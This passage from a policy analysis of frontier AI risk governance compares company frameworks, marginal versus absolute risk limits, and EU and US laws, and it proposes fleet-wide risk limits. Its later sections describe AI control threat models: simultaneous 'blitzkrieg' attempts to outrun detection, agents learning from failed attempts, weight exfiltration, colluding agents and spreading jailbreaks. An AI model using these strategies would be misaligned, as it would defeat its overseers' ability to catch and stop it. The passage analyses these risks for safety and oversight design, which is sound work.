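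What the sum includes matters as much as how it is calculated. The formula leaves out computations by Anthropic's other models. The whole report omits Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic released it after July 15. The definition also excludes harm from carelessness, and thezvi argues that much of the damage around OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A company could have a low total for misaligned computations and a much higher total for everything its models do.

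### Reviews by system and stage at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies the review to each "covered" deployment, meaning any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the framework's capability thresholds and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Examples include a frontier model before public release, an internal agent that substantially advances the state of the art, and an old model with a major new feature, such as customer fine-tuning. Staff prepare one report on the system's abilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

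OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm before anyone outside the company used it. This second requirement became relevant when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's rule handles some changes better than a rule about new weights would. When the invented developer opened its API in June, it would probably have needed a new review, even though the model was the same. The increase from 300 internal agents to 3,000 is less clear, because it would trigger a review only if somebody decided that the existing reports no longer applied. The process also doesn't require OpenAI to add up the risks of its covered deployments, so ten deployments could each pass without anyone looking at the total.

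OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Requiring one before training puts the decision at a stage when the developer loses relatively little by stopping and no dangerous weights exist yet. But the developer then has to forecast the model's abilities and how it will use the model. A case that assumed 300 internal agents would provide little evidence that running 3,000 was safe, so it would need either a limit on use or a promise to reassess safety if use grew.

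OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The new version would need to handle cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which agents running different models worked together. Reviewing one model at a time could miss part of the danger in such cases.

Google DeepMind also applies its framework model by model. If a model reaches a capability threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For the AI research thresholds, it also requires this review for large-scale internal deployments, where such a model would do most of its work. The size of a deployment therefore affects both whether a review takes place and the later estimate of remaining risk. Under this process, an internal model like Model 2 would need a safety case only if it had reached one of the research thresholds.

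Both companies know more about each system when they review it than Anthropic can put into a report that comes out two to four times a year. A review tied to a release also gives someone a clear opportunity to stop the release. Anthropic's Risk Report is better suited to finding risks that build up between decisions, but the models it covers are already in use by the time it appears.

### Marginal and absolute risk

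All of these reviews depend on whether the company assesses absolute risk, which is the whole risk a system poses whatever other systems exist, or marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. If a chatbot gives a criminal instructions that three other chatbots would also have given, the absolute risk may be large and the marginal risk close to zero.

Anthropic's first Risk Report uses "absolute risk" in a slightly different sense, to mean the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. It defines marginal risk as what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Suppose Anthropic's systems had a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, but added only 0.05 percentage points to the risk from its rivals' systems. The absolute risk would be 0.2% under the usual definition. Under Anthropic's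 definition, it would be about 1.2% for an industry of six similar, independent developers.

Anthropic's version is a useful check on a company that considers itself too small to matter, because it is based on what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. It is harder to use as a limit, since the result depends on the number of developers. The current policy adds to the confusion by also using "absolute risk" for the risk that remains after a company's own safeguards, which is closer to the usual meaning.

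### Five negligible steps

A marginal limit can let risk build up past the total limit when a company compares each model only with the one before. Suppose the invented developer accepts at most a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in total, and treats any increase of less than 0.2 percentage points as negligible. Its current model poses a 0.30% risk. Each of its next five releases replaces the previous model and raises the risk by 0.15 points. Every increase counts as negligible, but the fifth release poses a 1.05% risk, which is above the developer's total limit.

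| Release | Added to previous model | Added since the start | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | | | 0.30% |
| First | 0.15 points | 0.15 points | 0.45% |
| Second | 0.15 points | 0.30 points | 0.60% |
| Third | 0.15 points | 0.45 points | 0.75% |
| Fourth | 0.15 points | 0.60 points | 0.90% |
| Fifth | 0.15 points | 0.75 points | 1.05% |

Every release passes the marginal test, yet the fifth takes the total over the limit. If the developer had measured each release against the original model, the second would have failed. If all six models stayed in use, with independent risks at these levels, their combined risk would be higher still, at about 4%.

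Small increases in risk can also add up across companies. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each compares its new model with the other's latest, both can truthfully report a negligible increase every time while the total climbs.

Anthropic's 2024 schedule for full assessments guarded against this kind of drift because it measured the fourfold increase from the last fully assessed model. After three successive 1.7-fold increases, the third would have triggered a new assessment, since 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 is about 4.9. Anthropic's current rule for extra reports between Risk Reports is more exposed to drift. Under that rule, Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in system cards. If each release includes such an analysis, the baseline rises each time. The regular Risk Reports should catch the accumulated change, because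 they must assess the remaining risk from all public models.

Risk reports can track rising risk only if their ratings are precise enough to show it. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In a later update on Claude Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it rated the risk of misalignment "low", and it repeated that rating for Fable 5.1 in September, citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in cyber tests. The risk can therefore rise while the rating stays the same. Since thezvi finds no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", readers cannot tell how much the risk could rise before the rating changed.

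### Whose systems belong in the baseline

Koessler and colleagues ask whose systems the baseline for a marginal limit should include. The baseline could be a world without AI, a world with the AI of some earlier year, or today's world with every rival's model. The companies already choose different years when they define uplift for weapons, as the previous comparison of capability thresholds showed.

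The choice of baseline can hide most of the added risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1% without AI and rises to 2.1% after ten developers release similar models. Because the models are interchangeable, removing any one of them would lower the risk only to 2.08%. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its model adds 0.02 percentage points, given that the other nine exist. These ten contributions total 0.2 points, but the models together added 1.1, so the developers' figures leave out more than four-fifths of the increase.

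A fixed baseline, such as a world without AI, avoids this but can make a company responsible for a danger it cannot reduce. If a developer's nine rivals already offer the same instructions, its refusal would make almost no difference to a criminal. The fixed baseline is better for judging whether the whole industry has added too much risk, and the current baseline is better for predicting the effect of one company's decision.

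A higher baseline risk makes help that attackers could get elsewhere look less important, but it can make sabotage more important, because sabotage can make other dangers more likely. Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that would increase the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance is 2%, a 50% increase adds one percentage point. If rivals have already raised it to 10%, the same proportional increase adds five.

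### Anthropic's industry-wide argument

Before 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3. Anthropic now argues that the risk from all developers together is what matters to society. It says a careful company could increase that risk by stopping alone, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace and the careful company would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

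Suppose a careful developer poses a 0.2% yearly risk and a careless one 1%, for a total of about 1.2%. If the careful developer pauses and its customers move to its rival, the total rises only if the rival's risk grows by more than the 0.2 points that the pause removes. The pause would do harm if the rival's risk rose to 1.3%, but it would help if that risk rose only to 1.1%. The argument against pausing therefore depends on facts such as where customers would go and whether the rival could serve them, which a company can't just assume.

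Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes some firmer commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with models past that threshold can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection.

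Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with one careless competitor, which is the case its argument is about. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments do not cover, but outsiders would then have no rule to hold it to.

### The extra approval for marginal arguments

Anthropic restricts its use of the argument. If it decides that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower, it must publish additional analysis. This covers how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

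Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If a marginal argument plays "a major role", Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with the power to choose directors, must also explicitly approve it. This puts the decision before people who are less involved in running the business.

The rule still depends on judgments made inside the company. Someone has to decide whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role, and the policy assigns judgment calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is also one of the two people whose approval would be enough if the answer were no. A numerical limit on absolute risk would make that decision harder to avoid, though the estimates behind it would involve the same kind of judgment.

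OpenAI also allows for marginal arguments. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm what has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The last condition still allows protections to decline slowly if two companies take turns adjusting to each other. Google DeepMind does not go as far in its framework, but it describes its recommended safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

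### Critics' replies

Some critics accept the premise about society's total risk but object to how Anthropic uses it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the basic principle of the February rewrite is flexibility. The company must make strong arguments, but it can change the policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust it. After reading the August report, he also regretted the loss of if-then commitments, in which a company says in advance what it will do if something specific happens. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way around it.

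This matters more for marginal limits than for absolute ones. A company that has promised to stop at 1% can still revise its estimate or its promise, but either change is fairly easy to see. When the limit is measured against a moving baseline, the risk a company may add can grow without any change to the wording. Mowshowitz agrees that rules should sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict, but he wants it to be much harder to change them when a decision is already pending.

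Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but which risks count as unavoidable is open to question. A release can show competitors what is possible and give them a reason to hurry, so part of the baseline risk may be a response to the company that is using the baseline as an excuse. Mowshowitz mentions that worry about accelerating others is one possible reason not to release Model 2. If a new model adds 0.05 points directly and prompts rivals to add another 0.3 within a year, a calculation that holds the rivals' behaviour constant counts only one-seventh of its effect.

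Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the August report's discussion of both marginal and absolute risk. Publishing both at least lets readers notice when marginal risk stays small while absolute risk grows. In the earlier example, readers would have seen a marginal risk of 0.15 percentage points for each of the five releases and an absolute risk of 1.05% after the last one.

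## Laws: regulating the model or the developer

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but it cannot choose which of its activities a law covers. The laws in force in December 2026 still let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Whether these laws regulate the model or the developer therefore mostly determines what a developer must assess and report, and when.

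The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Federal rules are still proposals. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

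### What counts as one model in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that this model is an exception.

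The total includes the computing power used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. If 3,000 internal agents spend a month writing examples for the next model, the computing power they use counts toward that model's total, but computing power they use for ordinary work doesn't.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure. These criteria are the closest the Act comes to counting copies, but the number of users can be a poor guide to the number of copies. A model with 9,000 business customers that each run 100 agents has 900,000 instances but falls short of the presumption, while a model with 10,000 customers that each ask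 it one question a week meets it.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when an updated model is a new one. Anything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, is the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. A developer could sell a base model, a coding version and a medical version of it under three names, and they would still count as one model under EU law. This stops a developer from escaping its duties by splitting a model into versions. But a model can change greatly over two years of further training without becoming a new one, so the provider has to keep its risk assessment up to date.

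A customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, an indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, the customer would need about 6.7 × 10^25. A customer that used 5 × 10^25 would stay below the indicator, although a company that trained a new model with the same compute would use five times the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so 200 customers who each lightly adapt a model would normally not become providers of new models.

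The Act's coverage of internal models is less certain. It mainly applies to models that a provider puts on the EU market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether the internal work of Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is essential to the company's products.

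### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter gives no figure for acceptable risk. Each signatory defines its own tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability and harm. It then judges, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the model's overall systemic risk are acceptable. If they are not, the company has to reduce them before it goes ahead.

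A company makes this judgment separately for each model, and the Code does not require it to add the results up. The number of copies can still affect each judgment, because the Code's list of risk sources includes the number of users, how easily a model can run in parallel, and its interactions with other AI systems. A company must also update its report on a model if a material change in use undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A tenfold expansion could require an update, but the Code does not set a number of copies that triggers one.

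The Code lets companies do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must normally have been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. If these conditions are met, the company can skip the independent evaluation that the Code otherwise calls for.

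This avoids duplicate work when two models are nearly the same, but it does not limit how many similar models a company runs. If a company adds nine models that are each as safe as the first and used as much, all nine can qualify, even though the total expected harm from the company's models is ten times as high.

### Compute and revenue tests in the United States

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the company. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A company that uses that much computing power to train a model, or sets out to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

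Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, which has to explain how the company decides that a modification is substantial. It must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one document written to meet both this law and the EU's Code.)

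New York's legislature first chose a different test of size: $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models. The 2026 amendments replaced it with California's revenue test. Matias and Zhang, writing about the New York law, argue that compute thresholds cannot account for AI agents, and would look at autonomy, deployment context and tool use instead. Under a compute test, a model counts the same whether it only answers questions or has access to a company's bank account.

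Revenue depends more on how much people use a model. If a frontier developer with $100 million in revenue serves ten times as many paying customers, it may reach $1 billion and become a large developer without changing its model. Running ten times as many agents inside the company may not change its revenue at all, so the revenue test misses growth in internal use, which is the hardest kind for outsiders to see.

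### Federal proposals

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 22, 2026, keeps the 10^26 test but measures a company's size over 36 months. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would need a safety framework covering each of their frontier models and a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it. For very large developers, licensed organisations would also assess whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate.

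Congress has also had trouble defining a model. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, defined an AI model as a set of parameter values or weights, which would make every fine-tuned version a new model. The FRONTIER Act instead attaches some duties to a "substantial modification". This is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A large enough increase in copies might qualify even if the weights stayed the same. The Commerce Department would have to write the criteria.

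The bill's standard for acceptable risk is less sensitive to scale, because a model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose 300 agents produce $30 million in expected benefits and $10 million in expected catastrophic harm a year. With 3,000 agents, the figures might be $300 million and $100 million. Both fleets meet the standard, although the larger one is expected to do ten times as much harm.

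The bill is stricter on marginal risk than some company frameworks. It excludes information that people could get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same ones.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The existing bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could stop every copy the developer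 runs, inside and outside the company.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. In a framework published in June, Anthropic proposed covering developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because meeting either threshold is enough, such a developer would be covered if it spent $3 billion a year on research and sold nothing, but it would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

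*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, has no compute or revenue test. Within six months, federal agencies would define hazard levels for models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Government examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and have full access to check those safeguards. The hazard levels would apply to each model, but the examiners would see the whole company, so they could notice a growing internal fleet even if no rule required the developer to report it.

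Another outline, for a bipartisan SAFE AI Act, would require safety frameworks and incident reports while letting states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Common Dreams reports that Amodei's legislative outline of November 30 would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. That would cover internal agents from the start, but covering a later increase in their number would require a separate rule.

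### One developer under several laws

Suppose the invented developer trains a base model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it along with three lightly fine-tuned versions. It also runs 3,000 internal agents on the base model to help with AI research. It earns $600 million a year and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI development, including about $260 million to run the agents at $10 per instance-hour.

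| Rules | What they count | Effect of running ten times more copies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guidelines and Code | One model, including its versions and internal use | Same classification; the risk report may need an update |
| California's SB 53 | One large developer; one to four model reports; internal use | No new category; the next internal-use summary may change |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | One large developer; one framework; one to four models | Perhaps a substantial modification; perhaps "very large" status |
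| American AI Security Act (bill) | One to four models to review | A new review only if the change is a substantial modification |
| November framework (proposal) | A hazard level for each model; one company for the examiners | Not specified |

The range from one to four depends on whether the fine-tuned versions count as substantially modified. New York's tests would give the same number of developers and models as California's. If customers had made the three versions, neither the EU nor California would normally treat them as developers of new frontier models. To be treated that way, they would have to use a third of the original computing power under the EU's indicator, or 10^26 operations of their own under California's definition.

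Extra copies have the most complicated effect under the FRONTIER Act, which treats a developer as very large only if it passes both a $5 billion test for three-year revenue and a $10 billion test for development spending. Ten times as many paying customers could raise the developer's revenue from $1.8 billion to $18 billion. But the bill's definition of development spending doesn't mention the cost of serving customers, so that spending could stay at $3.6 billion. If the cost of internal agents counts as AI development, running ten times as many for three years would bring spending to about $10.7 billion, while revenue stayed at $1.8 billion. The developer would therefore pass both tests only if it expanded both its customer base and its use of internal agents.

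The result also changes if the agents use a model that the developer never releases. The EU treats that model and the public one as the same model if they come from the same pre-training run, but a model from a separate run may fall outside the EU's rules. California's law would still cover the internal use of such a model if its training exceeded 10^26 operations.

### The case for regulating the developer

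Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers based on characteristics of the company rather than of a particular model or its use. Their example is a law covering companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to do so in the current one. This approach would cover the invented developer as a single company, however many versions it released.

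They first argue that training compute is a weak measure of danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Regulators also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, synthetic data, and computing power a model uses to keep learning after release. If states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another.

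Supporters of compute tests can reply that they give regulators early warning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that training large models required scarce chips and energy that regulators could track, and that researchers could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. It also questions how long this will last. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect future frontier models to exceed today's thresholds anyway. The problem would then be that the thresholds also cover many less advanced models, which would spread a small group of expert regulators too thinly.

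A law could apply directly to models with dangerous abilities instead of relying on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, and that developers would have a reason not to test for them. A company that never tested its model for skill in biology would have no finding to trigger the law. Under the November framework, government examiners could run the tests themselves, which might address this problem. But that would require enough skilled examiners, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the government has much expertise to spare.

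Some risks also do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Together the two may be more dangerous than either alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may be more dangerous than one large model, even if none of the small ones meets a compute test. A thief could also steal a valuable training method without accessing any weights. Agents running different OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack, which supports the argument that risk can come from several models together.

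A supporter of model-based rules could accept all this and still want a review of each important model. A review gives regulators a specific decision to approve or stop, which a periodic report on a company may not. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow requirements for particular models, but want them to be part of a wider regime that covers the developer.

Another option is to regulate how models are used. This lets developers experiment freely and applies the rules where harm happens, which makes sense when a bank and a novelist use the same model. But a bank cannot easily detect that a model learned to deceive people during training, and lawmakers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system. Rules on use can also affect far more people than rules on developers. Under HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have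 had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps determine who sees the ad.

That example shows the danger of a broad definition, which a narrower law could avoid. Rules for a few dangerous uses, such as letting agents control a power grid, would affect far fewer businesses. They would also cover agents running on a small developer's model, which a $1 billion spending test would miss.

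Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers because companies change more slowly than their products. US law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because a bank's mistakes can make a previously safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory usually cannot become more dangerous because of what its maker does later. AI is closer to banking in this respect, since a developer can change a model's tools, safeguards or number of copies after release. A later proposal in Lawfare also draws on financial regulation, with an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

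Regulating the developer also makes it mostly unnecessary to decide what counts as a new model. A company could report regularly on dangerous abilities in any system it trains, stores or deploys. Between reports, it could disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial marginal risk of severe harm, whatever it called the change. An increase from 300 internal agents to 3,000 could qualify, but somebody would still have to judge whether the added risk was substantial.

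Companies might try to escape such a law by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. But the FRONTIER Act, which counts affiliates together, defines an affiliate as a company connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition could exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which is surely not what the drafters intended.

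The more serious objection is that large developers may not remain the only source of danger. A company that downloads an open model and runs 100,000 copies could spend almost nothing on research, so the $1 billion test would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread this way, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help no matter who was running the copies.

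## Whether to limit the whole fleet, and how to divide the limit

A law can make a developer assess everything it runs without limiting the total risk. A limit on the whole fleet would go further, and the argument for one has three premises:

1. Society bears the total harm from AI systems, however many copies cause it.
2. A limit on each instance does not bound that total as long as the developer can keep adding instances.
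3. Instances that share weights can fail together, so a fleet can do far more damage at once than any single instance.

If all three are true, some limit has to apply to the fleet.

Risks add up across developers as well as copies, so anyone who cares about total harm should want a limit on the whole industry too. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set such a limit through democratically legitimate processes. The fleet is still a practical place to enforce part of that limit, because one developer can usually slow down, correct or switch off every copy it runs.

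### What happens after a failed attempt

The claim that limits on instances do not bound the total relies on the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a guide to arguing that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, call this a "naive model", partly because developers react to failed attempts. Suppose a developer switches off all its AI systems as soon as it catches one of them making a serious attempt to cause harm. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts come one at a time and are independent, the chance of that is

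P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)].

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being caught, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is 1/21, or about 4.8%. This chance is no higher for a fleet that would have made a million attempts than for one that would have made a thousand. The naive formula, which ignores detection, gives a 63% chance of success after only 100 attempts. A larger fleet is, however, more likely to make a first attempt. If the chance of any attempt in a year is 10%, the yearly risk is about 0.48%, and it can rise to at most 4.8% as the fleet grows.

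Good detection can therefore bound the total without a limit on the number of copies, but only if attempts come one at a time. If 100 copies try at the same moment, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds before anybody can react. Clymer and colleagues call this strategy "blitzkrieg". They also warn that a system whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time. The case for a fleet limit is therefore strongest for failures that happen together or go unnoticed, and weaker for isolated failures that staff can catch and correct.

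### Benefits, popular systems and newcomers

Benefits also grow with use, so total harm may be the wrong thing to limit. Suppose that for every 10 million uses, a medical system prevents 20 deaths and causes one. A limit of one death a year would stop it at 10 million uses a year, even though another 10 million would prevent 19 more deaths than they caused.

Koessler and colleagues leave benefits out of the estimate of risk and consider them when choosing how much risk to accept. A regulator could therefore give the medical system a higher limit than an equally dangerous system that writes advertisements. The people who benefit may not be the people at risk. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

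The benefits objection is weaker for catastrophes, because the harm from a simultaneous failure can grow faster than use does. If every copy of an agent fails when one hospital in ten relies on it, the other nine can take that hospital's patients, but if all ten rely on it, the patients have nowhere to go. A fixed limit on the fleet makes the most sense for this kind of harm. For ordinary accidents, a limit on the rate per use, weighed against the benefits, may be enough.

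A second objection is that a fixed total penalises systems for being popular. Suppose each fleet's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is capped at 1%. A careful developer handles 10 billion tasks a year, each with a 1 in 500 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, so its yearly risk is 2%. To comply, it turns away half its users, who take their 5 billion tasks to smaller developers. The smaller developers' systems are 25 times as dangerous per task, so each can handle only 200 million tasks within the limit, and 25 of them are needed to serve everyone. All 26 developers comply, but the expected number of catastrophes has risen from one every 50 years to about one every four.

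This is a good reason not to give every fleet the same limit. A regulator could instead set a total for the industry, give larger shares to systems that do more work, and require every system to meet a minimum standard per task. But if it divided the whole total according to current use, a company founded next year would get nothing. The European Union's emissions trading system deals with a similar problem by holding back some allowances for new plants. An AI regulator could do the same and let shares expire every year, though whatever it held back for new companies would tighten the limits on systems that people already use.

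### Who controls the fleet, and who can measure it

A hospital that runs 50 agents cannot control what a bank does with the same model, so the developer should answer for the fleet and the hospital only for its own deployment. The hospital could still lose its agents because of accidents at the bank, just as an airline can lose the use of its planes when regulators ground that type of aircraft after a crash at another airline.

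The developer's control is also incomplete. If customers reach its model through another company's product, the developer may see their requests but not what their agents do next. Contracts could require customers to report usage and accidents, but the developer would depend on their honesty.

There is no complete answer to the objection that nobody can estimate fleet risk well. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the experts agreed with the concerns that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (average 1.23) and that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). They had no clear view on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment (0.00).

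Limits on instances also require estimates, and for common failures a fleet provides much better evidence than a test. The hypothetical developer's fleet completes more than 1,000 tasks a minute, as many as an entire pre-release test in the earlier examples. But the fleet's record helps little in estimating the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. For those, a regulator could limit something it can count, such as the number of copies with access to power grids. It would need to estimate probabilities to choose a sensible limit, but not to enforce it.

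The experts agreed that there should be types of threshold beyond training compute, capability and risk (0.94), and Schuett and colleagues list as an area of agreement that not all thresholds need to be based on the model. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 14 suggested thresholds based on the deployment context and the number of users reached, and one suggested looking at interactions between agents. These responses support looking beyond the model, but they don't show support for a fleet limit. Schuett and colleagues also caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

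### Assessing the parts, then the whole

The experts opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and preferred separate thresholds for different harms (1.22). Limits can also apply at several levels at once, and Clymer and colleagues suggest how a developer might assess a system at each level.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" starts with the AI macrosystem, which includes all the models, other software and people that a developer needs to run its systems safely. One example is OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. The developer has to show that the chance of the macrosystem causing a catastrophe is below a limit, such as 0.1%, over a fixed period called the deployment window. It needs a new assessment to continue after that.

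The developer first describes the macrosystem and where it will operate. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model copying its weights out of the company, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as how well it can keep out thieves. It then divides the macrosystem into small subsystems, for example one agent and the model that monitors it. For each subsystem, the developer estimates the chance that the subsystem will cause an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the others. After that, it assesses what the subsystems might do together.

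Skipping the last stage could hide a breach. Suppose there is a 0.06% chance that some subsystem causes a catastrophe by itself and, if none does, a 0.05% chance that several cause one together. Both figures are below a limit of 0.1%, but the total is about 0.11%.

Besides attacking at the same time, agents could threaten to stop running hospitals or power grids, or combine their abilities to do something that none could do alone. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the danger from combined abilities by comparing the quality of weapons research from 10, 100 and 1,000 copies. They consider it impractical to train a thousand agents to take over a mock company as a test. Instead, a developer could monitor messages between agents and estimate the chance that many forbidden messages would get through. It could also prepare to quarantine agents in case a jailbreak spreads from one to the next.

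### Dividing one yearly limit

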